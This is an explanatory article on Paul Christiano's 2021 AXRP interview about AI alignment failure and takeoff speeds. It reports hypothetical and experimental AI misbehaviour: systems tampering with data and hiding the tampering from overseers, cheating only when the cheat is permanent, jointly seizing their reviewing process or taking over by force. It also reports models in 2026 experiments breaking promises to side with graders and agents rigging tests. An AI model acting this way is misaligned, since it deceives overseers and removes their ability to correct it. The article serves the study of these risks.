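# Paul Christiano on AI Failure and Takeoff: The AXRP Interview of December 2021

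## The interview, its background and its reception

Paul Christiano is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. On 2 December 2021, the podcast AXRP released a nearly three-hour interview with him. He explains how people could lose control of the future to AI systems without any sudden revolt, how many years he expects the change to take, and what technical work might prevent it. He had already written about these ideas in blog posts over several years, but here he goes through them in one sitting with an informed host who repeatedly asks for his reasons.

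### The podcast and its guest

AXRP (pronounced "axe-urp") is the AI X-risk Research Podcast, where "x-risk" means existential risk. Daniel Filan launched it in December 2020. According to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021), he was then a PhD candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, and his first three guests were researchers from the same group. Filan usually talks with a researcher about a paper. He explains in *About* that he aims to get a sense of how the work might reduce the risk of AI "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential". The twelfth episode, with Christiano, covers his overall outlook instead of one paper.

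In 2017, Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory, the mathematical study of what a machine can learn from data. He then went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. Filan also introduced him as an adviser to the funder Open Philanthropy, a board member of the research non-profit Ought and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread he held that spring, he explained that he mostly wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions, and that he would probably have left sooner if a colleague's departure had not put him in charge of the team. He still valued applied work. He thought there was a reasonable chance that people would fail at alignment because they did a poor job under pressure, rather than because the problem is very hard,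 and he saw strong teams inside the companies as the best remedy. On 27 April, Christiano (2021) made public in *Announcing the alignment research center* that he was working full-time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new non-profit. He told Filan that after years of mostly writing code, "now I just stare at whiteboards." In 2026 he is still ARC's executive director, and he also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body where he used to be technical lead.

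The interview builds on four of Christiano's earlier posts. The oldest, "Takeoff speeds" (2018), which Filan brought up in the interview, argues against the view that AI will leap from very low to very high ability almost at once. "What failure looks like" (2019) describes two ways in which people could lose control of the future to the systems they have trained. "Another (outer) alignment failure story", from the spring of 2021, is an informal story, not offered as a forecast, about a world whose AI systems look successful by every available measure. When a reader of the AMA asked for his best guess, Christiano described a similar drift in which people make cruder mistakes. "My research methodology", also from 2021, explains why he spends his time inventing stories in which a training method ends in disaster and then looking for a method that survives them all.

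At the time of the interview, ARC had published little for months, and Christiano told listeners to expect a long write-up in early 2022. ARC released it slightly earlier, in December 2021, as a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human observer would believe.

### What Christiano means by alignment

Christiano uses the term intent alignment for the property that an AI system is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. The definition concerns the system's aim rather than its competence, so a system that tries to help but makes mistakes out of ignorance is still intent aligned, while a highly capable system with a different aim is not. He used the longer name to distinguish this property from a broader use of "aligned". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, he complained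 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about the alignment problem, applied the word to any AI that produces good outcomes when somebody runs it. Under that definition, alignment includes avoiding every possible mistake.

Filan asked how much an aligned system has to understand about its operator. He used an example from MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the task is to make a copy of a strawberry, identical cell by cell, without wild side effects. Filan asked whether alignment means agreeing with everything a person deeply values, or whether getting the strawberry would be enough. Christiano's answer was close to the less demanding option. He wants a system that is broadly trying to find out what he wants and help him get it, and he accepted that it may miss many of the intricacies. He worries about systems that flagrantly work against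 people.

A developer might end up with such a system because of how training works. A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that together turn an input into an output. A procedure called gradient descent, rather than a person, sets those numbers. Engineers run the network on examples and score the outputs, and gradient descent adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, repeating this many times. The score is called the objective, or the reward, and it can be anything a computer can calculate, including a prediction of how a human judge would rate the result.

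Christiano's example is an AI system that runs a warehouse's logistics from a remote data centre. Information about some days or weeks of deliveries returns to the data centre and, perhaps months later, enters a training run with a label marking it as a good week. Suppose the score depends on how long items took to arrive. A network could raise the score either by getting items out faster or by tampering with the recorded times. The warehouse owner wanted only faster deliveries, but gradient descent uses only the record, so both kinds of network look equally good as long as nobody notices the tampering.

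Filan questioned the word "trying" because it seems to borrow a picture of the human mind that he traced to the philosopher David Hume, in which beliefs describe the world, desires supply the motive, and the two together produce action. Gradient descent produces "just a bunch of numbers", which are not guaranteed to divide into beliefs and desires. Christiano agreed that the word is shorthand and will probably not fit real systems cleanly. He would be content with a system that had no intentions at all, as long as it was not trying to do something bad.

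What he offered in place of desires was a definition of optimisation that refers only to an observer's uncertainty. Take a computer that outputs a single bit, a 0 or a 1. The observer does not know which value will come out, and does not know which value would lead to human extinction either. Write b for the output and f for the fatal value. The bit is optimised for extinction, in Christiano's sense, if news of the output changes the observer's opinion about what is fatal:

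P(f = 1 given b = 1) > P(f = 1)

An unguided process would not produce this correlation, because a random bit carries no information about which bit kills people. If the correlation exists, something has steered the output towards the harmful outcome, whatever the internal mechanism.

The definition is subjective, as Christiano said. Two observers who know different things can reach opposite verdicts about the same system and both be right. Filan pointed out that an observer who is already certain that everything will end horribly has no uncertainty left to correlate, so the system would seem to pass. Christiano replied that a designer is rarely in that position. A designer may feel sure that whatever messages a system sends over the internet will lead to doom, while having no idea which messages it will send or which ones are dangerous. Those two unknowns are still correlated. This makes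 the definition more useful to somebody designing an algorithm on paper, as Christiano was by then, than to somebody who wants to test a finished network.

### How much he thought was at stake

An existential risk is usually defined as a risk of human extinction or of another event that reduces humanity's prospects as drastically. Christiano does not draw a sharp line around "drastically". He thinks in terms of the expected fraction of humanity's potential that a given cause would destroy, and he guessed in the interview that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse. In reply to Filan, he clarified that this figure is an average over all outcomes, including those in which alignment succeeds. If he knew that people would "mess up alignment maximally", he said, he would expect a loss close to 100%, though the result would probably still be better than a barren Earth.

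A 20% loss is very large for a single cause. Five such losses in succession would leave about a third of the original value, and ten would leave about a tenth, so there cannot be many such causes. In the 2019 conversation, Christiano used the same reasoning to explain why he was *less* worried than most of his colleagues. He told AI Impacts that the loss was about 10%, but called that "kind of a random number" and warned that he would give different numbers if they asked him again. He thought the loss was kept down by a series of what he called saving throws. There might be no real problem. If there was one, ordinary trial and error might deal with it, researchers might solve it on paper in advance, or people might decline to build machines that would destroy what they care about. None of these had to work perfectly, since luck with one could make up for weakness in another. He still thought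 the work was very worthwhile. If a thorough effort could cut the loss from 10% to 5%, and one more researcher supplied a thousandth of that effort, that person would save a twenty-thousandth of the future's value.

Near the end of the AXRP interview, Filan asked which uncertainties, if resolved, would most change what Christiano worked on. Christiano named three, including the moral question of how good or bad it would be if AI systems took over the world from humans. He guessed it would be "maybe half as good" as a future in which humans choose what happens in space, a number that is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones.

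On a scale where a barren universe scores 0 and a future that humans choose scores 1, Christiano's two statements imply a score a little above 0 for total failure of alignment and about 0.5 for an AI takeover. Yet he expects a bad failure of alignment to lead to a takeover. He did not reconcile the two statements, and Filan did not ask him to.

The two estimates may answer slightly different questions. The near-total loss applies to the worst case, in which people get alignment as wrong as they possibly can. The estimate of half looks more like an average over the many kinds of AI system that might take over, and it includes Christiano's doubt about whether what such systems went on to do would have value of its own. He had also expressed that doubt in 2019, when one of his saving throws was that even unaligned AI is "probably not that bad", although he immediately added that this one contributed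 little.

Christiano's headline figure of 10% to 20% is an expected loss, and converting it to a probability of takeover depends on how much value takeover would destroy. Suppose, for simplicity, that alignment can fail only through takeover. If takeover destroys nearly everything of value, an expected loss of 10% to 20% corresponds to a chance of takeover of about 10% to 20%. If it destroys half, the same expected loss requires a chance of 20% to 40%. Christiano gave neither range as a probability of takeover in this interview, and people who quote his "10% to 20%" as one are adding their own assumption.

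The exact value did not matter much for his plans. At one half, he said, a takeover is bad enough to justify working on alignment, though he would still much prefer it to extinction. If somebody persuaded him that the value was much higher, he would at some point switch to working on other risks from AI. He thought this was the least likely of his uncertainties to be resolved.

Christiano attributed only about half of the total danger in the early shift from human to machine thinking to alignment. Part of the rest was war, which AI could help to start or escalate. Further out, he expected AI to speed up history, so that changes which used to take decades would take a couple of years and later a couple of months. Wars and failures of coordination that would have been centuries away would then arrive within a few years. To the people living through it, a nuclear war in such a period would look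 like something that "our crazy AI" had done. Christiano compared this to calling nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution, which he thought was a reasonable way to classify it. But he thought these later dangers were largely for a future civilisation to handle, with AI systems doing most of the work, and he concentrated on the period before those systems are competent enough to help.

Apart from misalignment, the risk that scared Christiano most in that early period was that humanity would come to want the wrong things. People are still working out what they value and how they should live together, largely by talking to each other, and AI systems may bring far more skilful rhetoric into that conversation than anyone has faced before. If a world with AI and a world without it ended up with different ideas of what is good, Christiano would not know which to trust, and he found the difference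 itself frightening. A society that had talked itself into a mistake would not go back and correct it, because it would by then be happy with where it was. He granted that the internet and the telephone changed the same process, and he expected the effect of AI to be larger but not different in kind. He also acknowledged critics such as Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these questions, who often argues that people neglect such risks in favour of the danger that everyone dies.

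### Reception

Filan cross-posted the transcript to LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and to the more specialised Alignment Forum. The episode had 38 points on LessWrong's *AXRP* page in January 2026 and 22 in the Alignment Forum's list of episodes, Filan's *AXRP*, in May 2026, with no comments on either.

The score was respectable for the podcast, since only two of the eleven earlier episodes on the Alignment Forum had scored higher. The lack of comments was more unusual at that stage. Nine of those eleven episodes had drawn at least one comment, although most later episodes have drawn none. Length may have been a factor, since LessWrong lists the transcript as a 126-minute read. Lack of interest in Christiano's views is a less likely explanation, because his *AMA* had drawn 144 comments seven months earlier.

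## How failure could build up while AI systems keep working well

Filan put to Christiano the common view that if AI's abilities grow gradually, people will meet a mildly misbehaving system long before a disastrous one, and engineers will fix the fault. Christiano accepted much of this. He expected small failures to appear and people to fix them, but he worried that the easiest fix would stop the bad behaviour without removing its cause. People could then keep applying that fix, successfully each time, until they met a failure they could not undo.

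### An employee who only wants a good review

Christiano asked listeners to imagine an employee who cares only about getting good performance reviews, not about the employer's welfare. Such a person can still be worth hiring, because if the employer judges the work sensibly, the best way to earn a bonus is to come up with good ideas, build things and point out problems. An AI system that aims only for a high score would do useful work for the same reason, and Christiano thought poorly aligned systems could add a great deal of value for a fairly long time.

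Suppose the employer reviews the work once a week. One week the employee fakes some figures, or steals from the firm to pay a contractor to do the job, and gets an excellent review. The employer finds out the next week. If the employee is an AI system, the employer can change its objective so that a good score requires a good week and nothing that looks suspicious over the following month. This lengthens the evaluation horizon, the time after an action over which its results count towards the score. A system that can foresee the employer discovering the fraud within a month stops faking its weekly figures, but it still aims only for a good review. When a slower fraud comes to light, the employer lengthens the horizon again, eventually to several years.

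Christiano gave no formula, but a simple one shows why the fix is so effective. Let H be the evaluation horizon, and let d be the time that passes before a particular cheat costs the system anything. The cheat pays if

d > H

Every cheat that people have caught and punished has a finite delay d before it surfaces, so people can always choose a horizon H long enough that no known cheat benefits the systems. The cheats that still benefit them take longer to surface than any that people have seen. For some of these, d is infinite, so no horizon is long enough. Christiano described two such cases, one in which the systems hide the truth from humans forever and one in which humans discover it after they have lost control of the reviews.

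Christiano describes a world in which machines do nearly all the thinking, with perhaps 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems of human ability. People there can check on one AI system only by asking others, which also aim for a good review in three years' time. If the systems can seize the reviewing process together, they can give themselves perfect scores permanently. People who noticed would struggle to give the work to anyone else, because nobody else could do it as efficiently and the systems might already control the process for reassigning it.

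### Why people might go along with it

Filan asked why anyone would choose a "transparently silly" remedy that so predictably leaves room for disaster. Christiano doubted that it would look silly at the time. He gave the example of a system that cares about its reviews over the next five years. It has never misbehaved, and everything harmful that people can think of would come to light within five years. In any given year, it is hard to judge whether the system could do something worse, and Christiano said that "maybe even at the point when you're dead, it's a complicated empirical question".

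The remedy would also have fixed every failure seen so far, and anyone who warned about the next one would have to describe something slower or more elaborate than any known case. Christiano expected many people to feel vaguely worried that AI systems might all fail together, but he did not think the worry would lead to action without a clear measure to demand. The obvious measure, holding back some uses of AI, would be expensive, and each developer could object that a less careful rival would carry on.

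Competition would also leave the world under the control of people willing to risk catastrophe. Christiano imagined an algorithm whose outputs are especially likely to be profitable and especially likely to be catastrophic, in both cases for reasons that people do not understand. A firm that uses the outputs does better business but runs some risk of catastrophe each year, and any firm that refuses leaves the profit to its competitors.

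Christiano expected engineers to have many techniques that each help somewhat, but no easy way to tell which ones fix the underlying problem and which only fix current problems.

The COVID-19 pandemic had made Christiano more pessimistic. He repeated a friend's remark that it was like an ink blot test, in which everyone sees the lesson they expected, and his own lesson deserves the same caution. He had thought people might have an untapped ability to do hard new things in an emergency. They greatly disrupted their lives and put many clever people on the problem, but he placed the result at around the 25th percentile of his expectations. When he described an AI disaster, people used to ask why future engineers wouldn't just adjust the objective or decline to deploy the system. He thought the pandemic had settled that argument, because in 2020 and 2021 societies failed to do many things that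 a person telling the story in advance would have assumed they would "just" do.

The comparison is loose because the pandemic's harm was plain to see, while the employee story depends on results that look good. Visible harm should make a response easier, so the AI case could go worse. But Christiano also said that a group does much better if it has prepared for the exact emergency it faces, and some people have been preparing for this one for years.

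### Where the bad motives could come from

Christiano used the warehouse example to explain how training might produce a system that cares about its score, which is an assumption of the story so far. Suppose the network tampers with the delivery figures on their way to the data centre. The staff discover this and add the episode to the training data, labelled as very bad.

The new example fits two lessons. The network could learn to leave the figures alone and get the goods out, or it could learn never to let a report of its tampering reach the data centre. Christiano thought there was a natural sense in which the second, dishonest lesson is "the right behavior for the algorithm", because only data that arrive can affect the score. More examples of detected tampering do not rule out that lesson, since the report got through in every one of them.

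He also described a route he called "radically more speculative", in which the network ends up with some arbitrary goal, such as filling the world with paper clips. It would want future networks to share that goal, and gradient descent preserves whatever scores well. It therefore runs the warehouse exactly as people wish, so that training produces more networks like itself. It has no lasting interest in the delivery figures, so once it could defend the data centre, it could stop cooperating and seek more computers.

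A system that aims for good figures has a reason to cheat whenever it expects to get away with it, and it will sometimes misjudge and get caught. But a system that aims to make paper clips would risk its future by cheating on small things, so its record could show no cheating until the final failure.

### Many systems turning at once

If a single system seized its own data feed, people and other machines would soon try to stop it. The catastrophe Christiano described requires many systems to act together, and he thought a common interest might be enough to make them do so. All the AI systems would want the incoming data to look good, and if they converged on the same plan, they could probably corrupt it permanently. Systems with arbitrary goals might instead fail in a cascade, with some giving up on pleasing humans and grabbing influence, and others following.

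In Christiano's default picture, the world would "gradually drift off the rails" as humans understood less and less of what was going on. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives orders to subordinates, sees nothing happen, and can't find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible. He expected little open conflict because he assumed that, in the cases where people fail, they are not pushing back very hard.

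If humans did push back, Christiano expected violence. Unless people were very careful, AI systems would by then be running most of the important militaries. Humans who tried to switch them off would be a small minority, and the AI systems could easily crush them.

### The two stories of 2019

Christiano had already described a quiet failure and a violent one in *What failure looks like*. In the quiet one, which he called "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, and human reasoning gradually loses influence over everything else. Police forces drive down reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors try to change the world with their profits, and advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. These investors closely resemble the rich person in the interview.

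In the violent story, AI systems seek influence and behave well as long as that gains them more of it. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack leaves society unable to recover if many automated systems fail together. Some fail, the shock spreads, and the systems now have more to gain from the aftermath than from obeying. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", though he said it could also happen without open destruction, for instance if military leaders gave an order and nothing obeyed.

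The employee story connects the two. In 2019, Christiano warned that people who are good at stopping small failures might never see a medium-sized one. In the interview, he added a mechanism in which the longer horizon removes the small and medium failures and selects for systems that cheat only when the cheat is permanent.

Readers had raised several objections in the comments under the 2019 post. Wei Dai thought that AI could go wrong in too many ways for one story to cover most of the danger, and that a vivid story would make readers forget the other dangers. Christiano replied that he was describing only what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. He sorted Dai's other scenarios into separate problems and factors that would worsen the failure he described, but Dai thought he had misclassified two of them.

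Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, complained that the post's ending was obscured. Vox, the news site, had read the post as a forecast that humans would become irrelevant, but the story also implies that machines end up with the military power to take everything by force. Christiano conceded that he had miscommunicated the ending. He had played down robot armies because humans would already have lost control by the time the armies mattered, and because talk of armies suggests that human unity would solve the problem. He was more explicit about the militaries in 2021.

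Shulman also doubted that a long drift was stable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and repair the damage, and that if they had lost the power to do so, they would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that a takeover by force would follow the quiet phase, perhaps within about a year, because he expected events to be moving so fast by then. The employee story is a partial answer to Shulman's point about using AI to repair the damage. A system that pursues good reviews will produce alignment research that reviewers like, which helps only to the extent that they can tell good research from bad.

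Richard Ngo, who also works on AI alignment, objected to the idea of a joint revolt. He argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He pointed out that nobody expects every national leader to launch a coup on the same day, even though the world might not recover if they did. Dai answered with China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without any binding agreement. He thought today's leaders hold back mainly because a coup would gain them little. Ngo remained unsure and thought the answer depended on whether each AI system's power was comparable to a company's or a country's.

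### What the argument needs

Christiano's story requires several things to be true. People have to hand most work to AI systems, including the work of checking other AI systems. Training has to produce systems that care about the score rather than the task, and punishment has to make those systems more patient instead of more honest. There has to be a way to cheat permanently, and enough systems have to attempt it at about the same time while too few warn the humans. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios in general also assume that AI progress continues without interruption.

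Developers who wait three years for each score will collect very few scores during a transition that Christiano expected to take only a few years. They would instead have to reward a prediction of how a reviewer will feel in three years, or hope that a system trained over months behaves well over longer periods. Either might work, but the system's patience would then depend on how it generalises, and the employer could not guarantee it just by moving a deadline.

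Christiano told Filan that he was not very convinced by people worried about AI who argue that a misaligned system would always pretend to be aligned, so that researchers would never see the problem before it was too late. Some misaligned systems might keep up the pretense for a long time to gain control of the stars, but many others might exploit a loophole to get a good review, or take what they could and retire to an island in the Caribbean. Researchers could study those failures. He was less sure that institutions would learn from them, because a company eager to deploy its system can always reply that it has fixed that particular problem.

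### Evidence from 2026

Two experiments are relevant to the assumptions about motives and joint failure. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish a model that does what its developers intend from one that does what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. The two models behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, which is why the employee in Christiano's story looks so good.

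The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. A second copy got documents with the roles reversed. Each copy then got a task it could complete only with a certain file-editing tool, but had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in one training run, which included no safety training.

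| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested four versions from the same run on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority.

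This is good evidence that training can produce the motive in Christiano's employee story. But it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and it does not test whether a model would wait years for a chance to cheat. It also cannot distinguish between his two routes, because a model would follow the grader whether it valued the score for its own sake or used the score to protect another goal. The models also revealed their motive fairly often, as Christiano's counterweight would suggest. On tests designed to provoke this behaviour, they reasoned openly about graders in about 30% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in about 40%, so monitoring their written reasoning would miss some cases.

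*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments relevant to joint failure, with 20,111 AI agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to rig their code to pass and to report any task they could not complete. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's rigged code had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

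Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds.

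AI systems can therefore go wrong together without a plan, or even a shared goal beyond passing the test. But this contagion is much easier to stop than the one Christiano feared. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12%, and when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a successful cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, so the high rates of cheating may not carry over to other models. The agents also cheated openly, on small tasks, with nothing to gain from waiting, whereas the systems in Christiano's scenario hold back until they can win.

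### Losing control to systems that seek no power

Humans might lose their influence even if no AI system wanted to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reason to keep people reasonably content. They argue that as AI replaces human labour and thought, that reason weakens, and so do direct forms of control such as voting and consumer choice.

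This resembles the quiet story of 2019 more than the employee story, and it calls for a different remedy. In the interview, things go wrong because AI systems are not trying to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each system could do what the firm or ministry running it wants while people as a whole lost their bargaining power. Even if its machines are obedient, a government that can fund itself by taxing automated firms and defend itself with automated forces has less need of its citizens' consent.

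## How fast Christiano expected the transition to be

The faster AI takes over human work, the less time people would have to notice such failures and respond. Christiano estimated for Filan how many decades will pass before AI makes people far more productive, and how long AI will then take to make human labour obsolete, a period known as takeoff. He was very unsure about the first estimate and somewhat more confident about the second, although he knew that most people outside his field would find his view of takeoff strange.

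### The two forecasts

Christiano gave a 5% to 10% chance that within ten years (by about 2031), AI would make most human activities much faster and then take over most jobs. He put the chance at about 25% within 20 years and about 50% within 40.

Christiano measured takeoff from the point where AI has effectively doubled human productivity to the point where humans are effectively obsolete. His best guess was one to five years, and he used three as an example. Later in the interview he said his expectations were anchored to a "one to two year takeoff", because AI systems take about that long to get a couple of times better. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of the whole change taking a month.

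By October 2023 his timelines had shortened. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast there was a 15% chance that AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun, by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. Building one is much harder than taking over most jobs, so his timelines had shortened by more than the percentages alone suggest.

### Why a few years counts as slow

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it doubles within any single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. In 2021 the world economy was doubling around every 20 years, so even a slow takeoff would bring global growth several times faster than any that people alive today have experienced.

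His argument for this was that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still transform the economy, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that weaker ones had already changed radically.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In a forum discussion, he put 10% to 20% on the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagined. He had first described his threshold for "fast" as a jump without historical precedent. He conceded the mistake when a reader pointed out that AI Impacts had found two similar jumps in estimates of economic output from around the time people took up farming.

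### Where the forecast comes from

Christiano began with a rough estimate that the cost of getting a given result from an AI system halves about once a year, through better hardware and algorithms. In 2021 this mattered little, because cheaper neural networks do not make a self-driving car much more useful. But if AI systems can replace researchers or labourers, running twice as many of them is more like having twice as many workers.

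Much of the visible progress of those years came from companies spending more. Christiano estimated that spending on the largest training runs was doubling a couple of times a year, and that scale accounted for more than half of the improvement people noticed. He did not expect spending to keep growing that fast through takeoff. The number of researchers was also growing quickly, but could not do so for much longer. His best guess was therefore that progress in hardware and algorithms would be a little slower than in 2021.

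However, developers can use a fall in costs to train a larger model instead of running more copies of the old one. Christiano guessed that doubling the size of a brain is worth about as much as quadrupling the number of people.

AI systems can also work on improving AI. If they make research twice as fast, later improvements arrive sooner. Christiano thought this would eventually produce a series of doublings, each much quicker than the last. If the first takes six months, the next three, and so on, the whole series fits into a year, unless something else becomes the bottleneck.

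Filan objected that the ordinary economy has a similar loop, since richer societies can support more people, who have more ideas, and yet it has not produced runaway growth. Christiano called himself "more hobbyist than expert" on such questions, but answered that growth did accelerate over the long run, from a time when human output doubled only every 10,000 or 100,000 years. He gave two reasons the acceleration stopped in the 20th century, neither of which applies to workers that a company can copy. Food no longer limited population, so extra output no longer produced extra people, and the world had begun to change about as fast as humans can raise and train a new generation.

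### A model with two curves

Christiano also offered a simpler reason to expect a quick change, one that does not depend on AI improving itself. Suppose humans and AI systems are interchangeable, so total output is the sum of what each produces. Human output grows by "a couple percent" a year and AI output by about 100%.

Suppose human output starts at 100 and grows 3% a year, while AI output starts at 10 and doubles every year. The starting values are illustrative and do not come from Christiano.

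| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 12% |
| 2 | 106 | 40 | 146 | 30% |
| 4 | 113 | 160 | 273 | 60% |
| 6 | 119 | 640 | 759 | 85% |

AI draws level with humans at the time t when

10 × 2^t = 100 × 1.03^t

so t = ln 10 / ln(2/1.03), or about 3.5 years. At that point humans and AI together produce twice what humans would produce alone, which is roughly where Christiano's takeoff begins. AI output reaches ten times human output after another 3.5 years, because closing a tenfold gap and opening one take equally long. This is near the middle of his range of one to five years.

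If AI output had started at 1 instead of 10, the two curves would cross 3.5 years later, but the period after the crossing would be just as long. This helps explain why Christiano could be unsure when takeoff would start but more confident about how long it would last.

Under the same model, the takeoff would no longer meet his definition of slow if AI output grew too quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* put the limit at roughly a tripling every year. At that rate, the first year in which total output doubles begins when AI is producing as much as humans. Total output has by then slightly more than doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff still counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year, the first such year would begin when AI was producing about half as much as humans. Total output would have grown by only about two thirds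 over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

Christiano acknowledged that real economies differ from the model. Work may need both humans and AI systems. If only people can do a tenth of every job, free and instant AI labour makes each job at most ten times faster. Energy, factories or experiments may become bottlenecks. The rate of AI progress also depends on how much effort goes into research. Christiano thought the curve would keep its basic shape despite these complications.

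A more detailed model by the researcher Tom Davidson gives a similar duration. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that the model's central prediction is about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

### The case for foom

Filan then asked him about the view known as foom, in which one company's AI goes from having no noticeable effect on the world to effectively running it in less than a month. Christiano first described the view as its supporters see it. AI systems might become good at improving AI before they become good at biology or running factories. Many generations of improvement could then happen inside one laboratory while the outside world looked normal. The final system would be so capable that it might need only seconds to work out how to take over using existing machinery.

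Christiano disagreed mainly about the numbers. If human researchers double the productivity of AI systems every year, then AI systems that match those researchers add the equivalent of a second team, and the next doubling takes about six months. That is fast, but too slow for a takeover within weeks.

He also expected the company involved to be enormous. By then AI would be one of the world's most important industries, and he pictured a "crazy $500 billion project at Google", with the whole world watching and the government treating the firm as a strategic asset. He granted that the firm might use its AI mostly to automate itself. He still found this scene "pretty scary", and was not sure his disagreement with foom made him much less afraid. The disagreement mattered more for research, since most alignment work would take place inside that project, and AI systems would do much of it.

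Yudkowsky attacked the same reasoning in a long written exchange with Christiano in September 2021, published that November. His best example was a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out if each neutron in a pile of uranium produces 0.999 new ones on average, but grows without limit if each produces 1.001. A tiny improvement in the pile therefore has a huge effect, and Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold. He also pointed to chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

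Christiano had already answered the second point in his 2018 post. He argued that AI's usefulness should rise more steadily because developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can, while evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. On self-improvement, he asked why AI would need to double its abilities in ten seconds before overtaking human researchers, since it could overtake them as soon as it was about as fast as they were.

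The reactor example shows that gradual improvements can have sudden effects. But the speed of a chain reaction also depends on how long each generation takes, and Christiano's argument was about the length of a generation. For the example to support foom, Yudkowsky needed a reason to think that a generation of AI research could shrink from months to hours before AI had visibly changed anything else.

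Christiano did give a reason why the economy might show little warning. Regulators and other institutions can keep useful AI out of hospitals, building sites and many other places, but no such barrier stops an AI laboratory from using it in its own work. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth of perhaps 5% a year until everybody died. Christiano accepted that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

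### The "secret sauce" and how to test for it

Filan also raised the possibility that intelligence has a simple core, such as an equation for ideal reasoning, and that whoever found it would suddenly jump far ahead of everyone else. Christiano had no strong view on whether such a core exists, but he objected that large fields very rarely overlook a simple idea that makes a huge difference. He thought that a clever algorithm that helped as much as a tenfold increase in computing power would be an exceptional find, and that such finds get harder as a field matures. He thought they were more likely in machine learning than in a field like aircraft design.

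Christiano said that a long run of small, predictable gains would support his picture, while occasional large wins, especially by small groups that had been lucky or unusually insightful, would make him more sympathetic to foom. The sudden success of Google DeepMind's programs at Go is an awkward case for this test. He attributed much of that jump to a sharp increase in research effort, but said he did not know how many people had worked on the problem before.

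### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question they disagreed on that would soon have an answer, and found one in whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for secondary-school students. In November 2021 Christiano put the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 below 4%. He raised his estimate after looking through past papers and finding that four solved problems were enough for gold more often than he had remembered.

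Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the final terms of the bet. An AI built before the contest had to reach the gold-medal standard within the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, but used problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

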